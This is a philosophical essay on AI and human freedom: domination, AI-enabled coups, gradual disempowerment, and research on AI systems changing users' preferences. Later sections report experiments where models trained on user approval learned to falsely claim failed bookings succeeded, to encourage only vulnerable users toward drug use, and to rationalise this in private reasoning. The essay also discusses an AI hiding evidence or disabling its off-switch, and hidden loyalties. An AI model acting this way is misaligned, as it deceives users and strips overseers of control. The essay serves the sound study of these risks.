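Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, discussed gifts from superhuman AI in a series of essays in 2008 and 2009 about what would make a good future. One responds to John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, in which people can get almost any power from machine minds, including the power to edit their own brains, and a single moment of weakness can ruin them permanently. Yudkowsky distinguishes letting people use dangerous powers they developed themselves from handing them such powers before they are ready. He suggests that the more dangerous a power is, the more of the work to get it people should have to do themselves, in the hope that anyone capable of building it will also be wise enough to use it well.

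This rule is a reasonable safeguard against impulsive self-destruction, though clever people aren't always wise. It would be a bad rule for gifts in general. Diabetics shouldn't have to make their own insulin, and Noor's interpreter isn't dangerous in the way a device for rewriting her own desires would be.

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky considers help that is safe but still weakens people. They may stop trying because they expect rescue, or the help may break the connection between their choices and what happens to them. He illustrates the second problem with an AI whose goal is for someone to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 and gives her the missing $250. If the AI would have made up any shortfall, she would have had $1,000,000 even if she had done nothing, though she seems to have earned nearly all of it herself.

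Now suppose that the AI gives her $1,000,000 whatever she does, and she again earns $999,750. She ends up with $1,999,750, and every dollar she earned added to that total. The larger gift leaves more of her future up to her. If she earns *e*, she ends up with $1,000,000 + *e*, whereas the first policy leaves her with $1,000,000 for any *e* up to that amount.

Yudkowsky concludes that an AI might help best by improving the rules people live under and keeping those rules stable and understandable, so that people can plan around them. This works better for Noor's career than for emergencies that threaten her life. She may want her success to depend on her own work, but if she collapses in the street, she will want an ambulance whatever she has done. Yudkowsky himself says that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or the AI found the cure.

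*Amputation of Destiny* extends the worry from one person to a whole society. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, enormously intelligent machines called Minds give people nearly everything they ask for. Yudkowsky objects that the humans are no longer the main characters in their own story. He compares them to the children in *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, who are supposed to save Narnia although the lion Aslan could do it without them. He would rather keep such minds off the "playing field" while people build a future for themselves.

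The Culture's citizens may still have free will, autonomy and plenty of options, but they lack the sense that anyone needs them. That would be a serious loss for some people, though more of purpose than of freedom. It may not affect everyone, since people still enjoy chess even though computers play it much better.

### A giver too powerful to refuse

The philosopher Michael Murray took the problem of overwhelming rewards and punishments to its extreme in "Coercion and the Hiddenness of God" (1993). He was answering the objection that a loving God would make his existence obvious to everyone. Lovering (2004), in *Divine Hiddenness and Inculpable Ignorance*, discusses a later version of Murray's reply, which runs roughly as follows:

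1. People can develop moral characters of their own only if they can choose freely between good and evil.
2. They can't choose freely if a threat or offer is so strong that only one course of action is reasonable for them.
3. If God's existence were obvious, the prospect of eternal punishment or of losing eternal bliss would have this effect on at least some people.
4. So, if God wants them to develop moral characters of their own, he must remain hidden.

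Murray compares a person facing an evident God to someone with a mugger's gun in his back, who cannot reasonably do anything except hand over his money. According to a lecture from Biblical eLearning, Murray thinks how compelling a threat is depends on its strength (how bad the punishment would be), its imminence (how likely the punishment is, how soon it would come and how clearly the person grasps that it is real), and the person's wantonness, or disregard for her own welfare. Murray argues that God can preserve people's freedom by staying hidden, which makes the threat less clear to them.

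Critics can point out that many people who sincerely believe in hell still do things they think will send them there. Murray could reply that their belief isn't vivid enough or that the punishment seems too distant to them. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, though, someone who obeys an evident God for fear of hell is responding to a very strong reason, so she could still have free will. Murray's argument works better as a claim about moral character. Kant thought that if God and eternity were evident to us, most people who obeyed the moral law would do so from fear, and none from duty.

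Lovering objects that hiddenness also stops some people from developing moral characters. Because God is hidden, some people conclude through no fault of their own that he doesn't exist and that no act is really good or evil. They then can't intend to do good or evil, and Lovering thinks they need such intentions to develop a morally good or bad character. If so, God would protect some people's moral freedom but undermine other people's.

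No AI could offer eternal bliss, so its rewards and punishments would be weaker than God's, but by Murray's other measures they could be more compelling. Noor can see that the adviser exists, it might detect most of what she does, and it could cut her off within seconds. If it also controlled her income and medicine, few people in her position would openly defy it.

The argument applies to an AI only if the AI's gifts depend on how people behave. Suppose the adviser rewarded Noor every time she visited her father. She might visit more often but become less sure that she was doing it for him, and he might wonder too. The AI might also reward bad conduct, whereas Murray assumes that God's commands match what is morally right. An AI could avoid the problem without hiding, by helping people whether or not they pleased it. If it rewarded and punished them in secret, it would still shape their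 conduct, and they would have no chance to object.

### When a gift leaves its recipient free

A gift is safest for the recipient's freedom when it comes with no conditions. Some conditions are harmless, such as paying a fair price or not using an interpreter to commit fraud. Conditions unrelated to the gift are more suspect, especially if they concern the recipient's friends, her politics or her loyalty to the giver. Conditions can also be unspoken. If Noor believes the adviser favours grateful users, she may censor herself even if it has never threatened her.

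The giver should also be unable to take the gift back, or else the recipient should be able to get it elsewhere. Teaching Noor Portuguese would give her something the adviser couldn't withdraw, while interpreting for her leaves her dependent on the adviser. Rival interpreters would help only if they were independent. If they all ran on one company's model, that company could cut her off from all of them. Even when the giver can't revoke a gift, the recipient should be able to give it up. An implant that nobody could switch off would free Noor from the company's threats, but she couldn't get rid of it if she came to hate it.

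The recipient needs to understand what she is accepting, including how it may affect her ability to give the power up later. Noor would need to know that her old skills could fade and that employers might come to expect the power. These effects may be impossible to predict when a technology is new, so a trial period might teach her more than a long explanation, provided she kept up her old skills during it.

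Finally, she needs to be able to leave and still live decently, even if staying would be far better. If the adviser's help made her life worth 1,000 and she could still return to a decent one worth 40, the gap between staying and leaving would be large only because the gift was so good. She might find it very hard to give up, but she could. Her position would be worse if staying were worth 30 and leaving were worth nothing, although the gap would be much smaller.

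A gift can leave someone free without meeting all of these conditions. A patient who would die without her pacemaker has no tolerable way to give it up, but she can live as she likes if it comes with no demands and any competent hospital can maintain it. If only one company could maintain it, and could stop at any time, she would depend on that company's goodwill even if it never demanded anything of her.

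## Power over people that is never used

A company that maintains someone's pacemaker could stop, but may never think of doing so. In the sixth version of Noor's story, her adviser has similar power over her. It could deceive her, alter her desires or leave her in Lisbon without an interpreter, but it has always treated her well. On most theories her free will is intact, as it is with the monitor that never steps in. But according to republican political theory, she has still lost a kind of freedom.

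### The kindly slave-owner

A slave whose owner never interferes with him can choose his own work, friends and hours. If freedom were only the absence of interference, he would be free, which seems absurd. Republican philosophers conclude that freedom is the absence of domination. The slave is dominated because he can do as he likes only while his owner is willing to let him.

*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) sets out the current form of the theory. An agent interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates a person only if it knows that it could interfere with her choices more or less at will, but she need not know this. The adviser could therefore dominate Noor even if she had never thought about what it could do to her.

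Domination matters most when it affects what Pettit calls the basic liberties, such as speaking out, moving house and managing one's own affairs. To judge whether people have enough protection, he asks whether they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A republican would worry about an adviser that could end Noor's career, but hardly about one that could only reorder her playlists.

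Someone who interferes with a person's choices does not dominate that person if he or she controls the interference. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) describes a man who gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and asks her to return it only at a day's notice. She restricts his choice, but on terms he set. Noor could similarly tell the adviser to hide job advertisements until she asked for them again.

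### The argument against a benevolent superintelligence

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this theory to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in numbered premises, which come to roughly this:

1. People should want to be free.
2. People are not free while something dominates them.
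3. Anything that can interfere in people's choices without their control dominates them, however kindly it behaves.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere in this way.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The example of the kindly slave-owner supports the third premise. Someone might dispute the fourth premise by imagining an AI that always asks people what they want and then does it. Sparrow replies that being consulted does not give people control. A government that listens is compatible with freedom only because its citizens could ultimately overthrow it, and people could not overthrow a superintelligence.

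Designers might instead try to ensure that the AI never wants to interfere. But Sparrow thinks people would be free only if the AI *could not* act against them, not merely if it *would not*, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. He also warns that locking in its motives would make any mistakes in them permanent.

Simpson notes that Pettit's republican theory accepts one kind of internal limit on a powerful agent, the kind that disables the agent as a phobia would. A surgeon too frightened of blood to pick up a knife cannot operate, even if she wants to. If training made the adviser similarly unable to interfere, the fourth premise would be false of it. This is a much higher standard than good behaviour. The adviser's engineers would have to show that no argument, instruction or unfamiliar situation could restore its ability to interfere. Even then, anyone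 able to retrain the adviser could remove the limit.

Luck questions the first premise. He points out that the same argument would give people a reason not to want a perfectly good God to exist, since God could also interfere at will and nobody could depose him. Luck thinks people should want the best amount of freedom, which may be less than the greatest amount. In his example, a decadent future humanity decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries, and a friendly AI that could stop this would be better than one that could not. He also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that children can't get the care and intimacy they need unless their parents have some unchecked power over them.

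This shows at most that the benefits of domination can outweigh its harms. Parents' power also normally ends when children grow up, whereas a superintelligence's might never end. And the story about the aliens assumes that the AI is right to step in, but the people it overruled might be unable to check this. Luck himself is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have this power.

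### Is the risk all that matters?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject the third premise. In *How Changes in One's Preferences Can Affect One's Freedom* (2008), they write that supporters of "pure negative" freedom hold that a person is unfree to do something only if other people's conduct or dispositions prevent her from doing it. In *Social Power and Negative Freedom* (2007), Carter says that prevention means making the act impossible, so even a death threat leaves a person free to do what the threat forbids.

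This view can still explain why most slaves lack freedom, because Carter also measures a person's overall freedom, which depends on which actions she can combine. A slave who has to flatter his owner may be able to speak his mind or avoid a beating, but not both. If a powerful agent is not disposed to interfere and nobody needs to flatter it, its power takes away little or no freedom. Kramer gives the example of a gentle giant who could overpower his neighbours but never would.

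A calculation shows where the two sides disagree. The risk to Noor from an agent is the probability that it comes to want to interfere with her, multiplied by the probability that it succeeds if it tries. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the adviser turns against her, and that it would then certainly succeed. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that a spiteful neighbour will want to harm her, but the police keep his chance of success down to 0.2%. Her risk from each is 0.1%.

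If only the risk matters, the adviser and the neighbour threaten her freedom equally. Lovett and Pettit (2019) argue in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that people should also have protection that works whatever the powerful agent wants, which means that *r* should be low however small *q* is.

Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, suggests that the two theories may reach the same judgements because those who have power over others are usually likely to use it. That is plausible for human masters, who are often tempted to do so. An AI reliably built never to interfere would have the power but be very unlikely to use it. Carter and Kramer would have to say that its followers lose almost no freedom, while Pettit would say it dominates them unless its design makes interference impossible.

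*Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that Pettit's reply to Carter and Kramer leaves him with a dilemma. One of his options is to concede that domination does not limit a person's freedom if she believes it is consistent with her best interests. If he conceded this, an AI could make its followers free just by persuading them that its power was good for them.

The risk-based view is reasonable if someone knows that *q* is tiny. But any estimate of *q* for an AI relies on tests that may not cover every situation the AI will meet, and it assumes that nobody will retrain the AI. Keeping *r* low protects people if the estimate is wrong.

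Followers of one AI also share their risks. Suppose each of a million followers has a 0.1% chance of suffering interference. If these chances are independent, about 1,000 people will suffer it, and the others can help them. If everyone depends on a single model that either stays benevolent or doesn't, each person's risk is still 0.1%, but either nobody suffers interference or everybody does, with nobody left to help.

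### Could anyone be free?

Simpson argues that if unused power destroys freedom, nobody can ever be free. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could together overpower him. If one master is hostile and the other two refuse to join in, the slave clearly depends on the goodwill of those two. He still depends on his masters' goodwill if all three are benevolent. Simpson compares the slave to a Dalit, a member of India's lowest caste group, who draws water from a village well that higher castes also use. Even if the villagers have sincerely rejected caste, only their convictions stop them from attacking him, and Pettit does not count convictions as a check. Any group of neighbours could likewise gang up on anyone, and a public strong enough to restrain its government could also crush any one citizen.

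Pettit replies that it matters whether a group with this power already exists or merely might form. Racist customers in a café dominate a stranger who enters if each customer knows that the others would back him up, but people who have no idea that they could act together do not dominate the stranger. The public's control over government also does not give the public power over individuals, because elections, courts and protests provide plans for restraining officials but not for persecuting a particular citizen. Similarly, the rules of the road enable drivers to avoid collisions together, but not to attack cyclists together.

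This reply works for crowds because they find it hard to coordinate. It works less well for AI, because a million copies of Noor's adviser share the same training, and their maker could send them all the same instruction at once. The copies could act together without any of them first having to check that the others would join in.

Simpson concludes that freedom partly depends on other people's virtue. On that view, an AI reliably built never to interfere could belong to a free society, as a decent neighbour does. But nobody could defend people against an AI more powerful than everyone else if it turned against them, whereas the other villagers could defend the Dalit if one villager turned violent.

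### Is the real complaint inferiority?

Niko Kolodny, in *The Pecking Order* (2023), argues that when people object to slavery and caste, they are really objecting to ranking below another person. As Pettit describes this view, power over someone subordinates them only if the stronger person uses or welcomes it, or the weaker person submits to it, for example by showing fear or gratitude. Subordination matters less if it is brief, limited or easy to escape.

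Kolodny thinks that a person can be inferior only to another human being, and that it makes no sense to call her inferior to a company or a state. If an AI isn't a person either, Noor can't be its inferior, so Sparrow's comparison of people to pets would be misleading. But she might still be inferior to the executives who control the AI. Kolodny says that the state, without its robes and badges, is "other people", and the same is true of a company.

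Pettit objects that Kolodny's view makes too much depend on attitudes. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If he regretted having this power and never used it, he might no longer subordinate her, but she would still depend on his goodwill. AI makes the objection stronger. A superintelligence that answered to nobody could control everyone's life without making anyone another person's inferior. People would surely still have a complaint, and Kolodny accepts that being under an alien power may be objectionable even without inferiority.

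### Who dominates through an AI?

Noor also has to consider the company that can retrain the adviser and any state that can command the company. Simpson discusses a test, suggested by Kolodny, for whether one agent has another in its power. The first agent has this power if its interference would happen were it to decide to interfere while everyone else's intentions stayed the same.

Under this test, the company dominates Noor if the adviser would obey the company's order to cut her off. The state dominates her if the company would carry out the state's order to do so. The adviser dominates her if it could cut her off before anyone stopped it. All three could dominate her at the same time.

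Now suppose the adviser would refuse to harm its followers, whoever gave the order. Noor would be safer from the company, at least until the company retrained the adviser. If the company could not retrain it, she would be safer still from the company, but nobody would control the adviser. It would then hold the power over her that an obedient AI gives to whoever commands it. To reduce the domination, designers would have to limit what the adviser can do to her.

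Hamilton argues in *Digital Domination* (2025) that social media and advertising algorithms, and the companies behind them, already dominate users. His examples include a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements won't spoil the surprise. The algorithm changes his behaviour without doing anything. Hamilton adds that states struggle to hold these companies accountable because the companies operate across borders and change their products quickly.

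A state strong enough to control those who hold power over others can itself become a master. Pettit thinks elections, independent courts and laws that apply equally to everyone can prevent this. His test is whether people have good reason to see a decision against them as tough luck rather than a sign of official hostility. If a government AI refused Noor's sister a permit, the refusal should not have depended on any official's dislike of her.

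### Can a system without a will dominate?

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), whose work Hamilton discusses, argue that an algorithm cannot dominate anyone because it has no will. They think replacing officials with algorithms could reduce domination by removing officials' discretion and the effects of their mood, hunger and pride. But they accept that a bank's lending algorithm could transmit its creators' will, so citizens would need influence over the bank.

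Whether the adviser has a will depends partly on how much a will requires. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it uses representations of its surroundings to achieve a goal reliably in varying circumstances. This definition doesn't mention consciousness, and he applies it to companies and states. An AI that finds a new route to its goal when someone blocks the old one seems to meet it. To dominate Noor, the adviser would also have to be aware of its power over her. Perhaps it only needs to represent cutting her off as an option, but someone who thinks awareness requires experience will disagree.

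Other philosophers argue that something can dominate people without being an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes "algo-bosses", programs that set warehouse workers' tasks and can cut their hours or dismiss them. The workers usually cannot contest these decisions. Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan argue that social structures and norms can dominate people. Most republicans reply that structures only help some agents to dominate others. In the warehouse, the dominating agent would be the employer, who installed the program and could remove it. This reply is convincing if the employer really could remove the program, but less so if the business could no longer run without it.

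The workers can demand a right of appeal without settling this dispute. Pettit points out that a complaint about domination does not need a culprit. People can address it to the state because the state can put things right.

### When some people's powers subject others

Noor's sister has never used the adviser, but a power that AI grants to someone else could still affect her. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), argues that in the extreme case AI could allow a small group, or even one person, to seize control of a state. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems able to do their jobs would make their cooperation unnecessary.

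Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. A leader could openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to him rather than to the law, such as military robots that obey only his orders. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train such a loyalty into its models, which might pass it on to the models they help build. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, develop weapons or break into computer networks. The report recommends rules against using AI for coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to powerful capabilities among several institutions.

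The argument assumes that AI can replace enough of the people who might refuse to help, and that opponents won't have systems good enough to resist. A seizure of power is harder if several rivals have similar systems. But on Pettit's theory, the harm to freedom begins before any coup, once a leader could take over at will and knows it. Everyone in the country then depends on his restraint, including people who have never talked to an AI.

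In the sixteenth century, Étienne de La Boétie argued that a despot's subjects could bring him down by withdrawing their support, because he depends on their taxes and obedience. Pettit replies that they may have no plan for withdrawing it together. A despot with an AI army and an automated economy might survive even if they all withdrew it together.

### Losing control without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose collective control even if nobody tried to take it. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People have some direct influence through voting and buying, but they also have influence because they are needed. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve human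 interests.

The losses can reinforce one another. A company that replaces its staff to keep up with competitors weakens workers' bargaining power. A state that gets most of its revenue from automated companies then has less need to listen to its citizens. Those companies can spend their profits on lobbying, and AI can produce much of the culture that shapes people's political opinions. Each decision may be reasonable for whoever makes it, and nobody has to deceive or force anyone. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent and even threaten human survival.

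Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that this would happen if individual AI systems reliably did what their users intended at little extra cost. People could then ask their own systems to look after their interests. He is more worried about some people using AI to seize power. Critics can also point out that people would still have votes and property even if nobody needed their labour.

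Good advice would help, but it might not solve a problem of competition. Noor's AI could correctly tell her that automation threatens her influence, and that she will lose her job if she is the only one who refuses to use it. Voting and property rights protect people only while institutions enforce them, and the argument is that those institutions may gradually stop depending on people. How serious the danger is depends on whether people can agree on limits while they still have enough influence to enforce them.

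This kind of loss is hard to fit into Pettit's theory, because there may be no agent with power over everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Domination* describes William Clare Roberts's reading of Marx, on which market forces can dominate people, since producers must make whatever is most profitable or go out of business. On that view, gradual disempowerment could count as domination even if no agent is dominating anyone. Pettit holds that the state should support people when new technology makes their skills redundant, but under gradual disempowerment the state may also have less and less reason to listen to them.

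### Checks that a more capable AI might defeat

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Rost assesses a hypothetical superintelligent authority with a limited role on six dimensions: legitimacy, accountability, whether people can correct it or shut it down, non-domination, limits on its scope, and resilience. The authority fails on four. Better institutions might fix the failures concerning scope and resilience, but Rost thinks those concerning non-domination and giving citizens reasons they can understand require new political theory. Safeguards that are normally independent also start to fail together, because they all rely on people's ability to oversee the authority.

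A right to contest decisions is the most vulnerable to this problem. Noor can object if the adviser breaks a clear promise, but she may not be able to tell whether a complicated justification is sound. AI already out-argues elite human debaters in experiments. Another AI could argue on her behalf if it were equally capable and did not answer to the same company, but she would still have to decide which AI to believe.

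A real option to leave depends less on understanding the AI, because if Noor can leave the adviser and still live decently, she doesn't need to know why it acted as it did. But an AI could make leaving harder without her noticing, by letting her skills fade or discouraging her friendships. The option to leave also doesn't protect her sister, who never followed the adviser, and nobody can easily leave an AI that helps to run every state.

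Dividing control means that no single company, official or AI can act alone. This can work even when AI is much more capable than people, if several comparable AI systems check one another. It fails if those systems are copies of the same model or can secretly cooperate. Requiring human officials to approve an action jointly is a weaker check, because the AI might persuade each of them separately.

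Switching an AI off seems simpler, since pressing a button takes no special intelligence, but people would still have to recognise when to do it, and a sufficiently capable AI might hide the evidence or disable the switch. Rost adds that identifiable human institutions must hold this power, and that using it must not demand abilities they lack. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with people who correct it or shut it down. It is an open question whether anyone can build this into a system able to resist. If the switch works only because the AI chooses not to resist, people still depend on its goodwill.

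A body that could only switch the AI off would be less dangerous than one that could also direct it, because it could not turn the AI against anyone. But if millions of people depended on the AI for work or medicine, the threat to switch it off would itself give that body power over them. Noor might then need protection from that body, as well as an interpreter who could take over when it switched the AI off.

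## Designing AI that leaves choices to people

People would need less protection from an AI that gained nothing by changing them. Developers often train a system by rewarding it when users are satisfied, and the system can satisfy users either by giving them what they want or by changing what they want to match what it provides. Preferences are influenceable if an AI's own actions can change them, so that the AI can score better by changing the person. If a shift in users' tastes raises the score, training will tend to reinforce whatever caused the shift, even if nobody intended it.

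### A model of preferences that can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of the problem. In the standard model of a task, called a Markov decision process, an AI repeatedly observes the state of the world, acts and receives a reward, and one fixed rule sets every reward. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can alter. Their model has five parts:

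- *S*, the possible states of the world, each written *s*;
- *Θ*, the person's possible states of mind, each written *θ*, which include her preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- *A*, the actions open to the AI, each written *a*;
- *T*(*s′*, *θ′* | *s*, *θ*, *a*), the probability that action *a* leads from *s* and *θ* to a new state of the world *s′* and a new state of mind *θ′*;
- *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*; *θ*), the reward that a person in state of mind *θ* would give that step.

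If the AI acts *n* times, its designers want it to maximise the total of *R* over all *n* steps. But the reward for the same step can differ depending on *θ*, so they must decide which *θ* to use. They could use her state of mind at the start (*θ*₀), at the end (*θ*ₙ) or at each moment (*θ*ₜ).

Suppose Noor has moved to Lisbon and asks the adviser how to spend her evenings. It could recommend a local choir, which she would rate 6 by the preferences she has now. Or it could spend months getting her used to serial dramas that it generates for her. She would then rate her evenings 10, but by those earlier preferences she would rate them 2. The table adds assumed ratings for the other possibilities.

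| What the adviser does | Rating by her present preferences | Rating by the new preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the choir | 6 | 1 |
| Gets her used to the dramas | 2 | 10 |
| Says nothing | 5 | 5 |

A system that maximises her final preferences chooses the dramas, which score 10, over the choir, which would leave her preferences unchanged and scores 6. It gets full credit for satisfying tastes that it created. Carroll and colleagues say the usual way of training chatbots is similar, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

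A system that maximises her initial preferences compares 6 with 2 and recommends the choir. That seems right here, but the same rule would hold her to tastes she might otherwise outgrow. A therapy chatbot trained on what a patient wants today could encourage unhealthy habits of thought that he would have come to question. The rule doesn't always prevent influence, either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him hate it. An AI that follows his initial preferences would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he becomes.

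Scoring each moment by the person's preferences at that moment can still reward a system for changing those preferences, even though it sounds fairer. Suppose Bob dislikes conspiracy theories until a recommender has shown him one. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one and gains 100 each time after that, so it is ahead from the third showing onwards. Designers could stop the system from planning that far ahead, but short-term planning can also reward influencing people. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses users' trust only later, and YouTube explored longer-term planning partly to avoid clickbait.

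The adviser could use the preferences Noor would endorse after careful reflection, but somebody would have to work out what those are. Suppose the adviser gives probability *p* to her endorsing the new preferences and 1 − *p* to her endorsing the old ones. The choir's expected rating is 6 − 5*p* and the dramas' is 2 + 8*p*, so the dramas rate higher whenever *p* is above 4/13, or about 31%. So the adviser would change her preferences even if it estimated that she would probably object, because her new self would like the dramas more than her present self likes the choir. The adviser also talks to her every day, so it could influence what she concludes when she reflects.

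We can't tell from the numbers alone whether a change is good. The same numbers would describe a piano teacher who gets a reluctant beginner to love the piano, and most people would approve of that. Carroll and colleagues accept that their model can't directly represent what a person thinks about being changed. Noor may care about how her tastes developed as well as what they are now, and according to historical accounts of autonomy, how they developed matters.

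### Removing the reward for changing people

One remedy is to penalise a system for the changes it causes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on simulated users' past choices to predict how a new recommender would shift their preferences. They then trained a recommender to score well by three standards at once: users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and those they would have developed by seeing random content.

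| Preferences used for the rating | Ordinary recommender | Penalised recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random content | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalised recommender scored about 30% lower on users' current preferences. But it showed them things they would have valued under their original preferences, while the ordinary recommender's choices would have been worthless to them by that standard.

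The researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and real people's preferences change in more complicated ways. It is also hard to say which changes are safe. Few people would choose a random feed as the standard for how their tastes should develop, and the penalty would discourage changes Noor might welcome, such as coming to enjoy Portuguese films.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt try to remove an AI's incentive to change people without penalising change itself. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be like and deliberate interference can easily harm it, as with a person's political beliefs. An AI's action can raise its reward along several causal paths. For example, Noor might enjoy a recommended film because it suits her, or because earlier recommendations changed her taste.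 A path-specific objective ignores any path through the delicate part, which here is her taste.

To calculate it, designers estimate how her preferences would have developed if the AI had taken some default action. They then score the AI's real action by those preferences. If she would have kept her present tastes, the dramas rate 2 and the choir 6, so changing her tastes would not raise the adviser's score.

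In one demonstration, an agent earns a reward for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the short way as if the person were still blocking it, so the short way is worth nothing and the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short way, but it has no reason to cause the fall.

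This approach is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning side effects are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues tried the approach on a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever they saw. It slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Noor's preferences may be similarly unstable if she gets most of her ideas from one adviser. Designers also have to estimate what she would have been like without the AI's influence, and beyond a single step, they cannot do this from experiments alone.

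Other designs change how the assistant talks. Koralus, who also makes the case against nudging, favours AI that asks Socratic questions and lets people find their own answers. Such an adviser might ask Noor what she would miss about home before saying anything about Lisbon. Such questions might have helped the data analysts in the coin-flip trial form a view before the agent gave its own, though many who already had a view still abandoned it.

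Questions can steer people too. An adviser that asked only about Noor's career would draw her attention away from her father. An AI could also use questions to lead people into step-by-step commitments, which worked well in the petition experiments. Questioning wastes the time of someone who only wants to know when her train leaves. It is most useful for decisions that depend on a person's own values, provided the questions cover more than one side.

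### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training would in practice lead a model to manipulate users, which had been partly an open question. They had a small language model that already had safety training talk with users simulated by other models. The simulated users rated its replies good or bad, and the researchers trained the model on those ratings. They repeated this process several times.

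Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and could not see the tool, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described temptations such as drug use and rewarded the model for supporting them, so it learned to encourage users to give in.

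Most real users would not reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. A tester who imitated 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of missing every susceptible user (0.98^50).

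The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on public safety tests. The researchers also had another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the model began talking users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

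The researchers also let the model write private reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's answers, but the finding suggests that asking a model whether it is being manipulative is an unreliable test.

These were small models with simulated users, and the simulations assumed that some people reward harmful replies. Evidence from real people has since made that assumption more plausible. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it was too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken the signal that had kept flattery in check. Its routine tests had looked good, and people who tried the update had seemed to like it. Sharma and colleagues also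 found favourable ratings for conversations that had distorted users' beliefs. Neither case shows a commercial model picking out vulnerable users the way the experimental model did, but both show that approval can reward the wrong behaviour.

### What developers say their systems should do

Developers also publish rules for their models and use them in training. Anthropic's are in *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith. Under these rules, Claude may change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. It must not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, or create false impressions through selective emphasis. It should also encourage independent thinking and be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks to so many people that small nudges could make their opinions more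 alike.

These rules would forbid most of what Noor's adviser did to her. It used selective emphasis when it gave her forty one-sided facts, exploited her wish to be the brave one when it flattered her, and appealed to guilt she had no reason to feel when it pleaded with her not to close her account. The pension box it left ticked is harder to judge, because under the constitution Claude should both care about people's long-term wellbeing and respect their right to make their own decisions.

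The constitution allows people to rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for computer code, for example, may not want a lesson in writing it. But Claude has to guess what a person would endorse, which is the same difficulty as in Noor's choice of evenings. Askell and Carlsmith add that Claude may be manipulating someone if it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing them, or expects them to be upset if they found out. But a model that had learned to justify its behaviour, as Williams and colleagues' model did, might see nothing to be uncomfortable about.

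OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) promises not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or "for undermining human autonomy". That promise mainly concerns what people do with the models, whereas Anthropic's rules on manipulation concern what Claude itself does to the person it is talking to. In an earlier summary, OpenAI also addressed its models' own behaviour, saying that they should help users make their own decisions and not steer them with an agenda.

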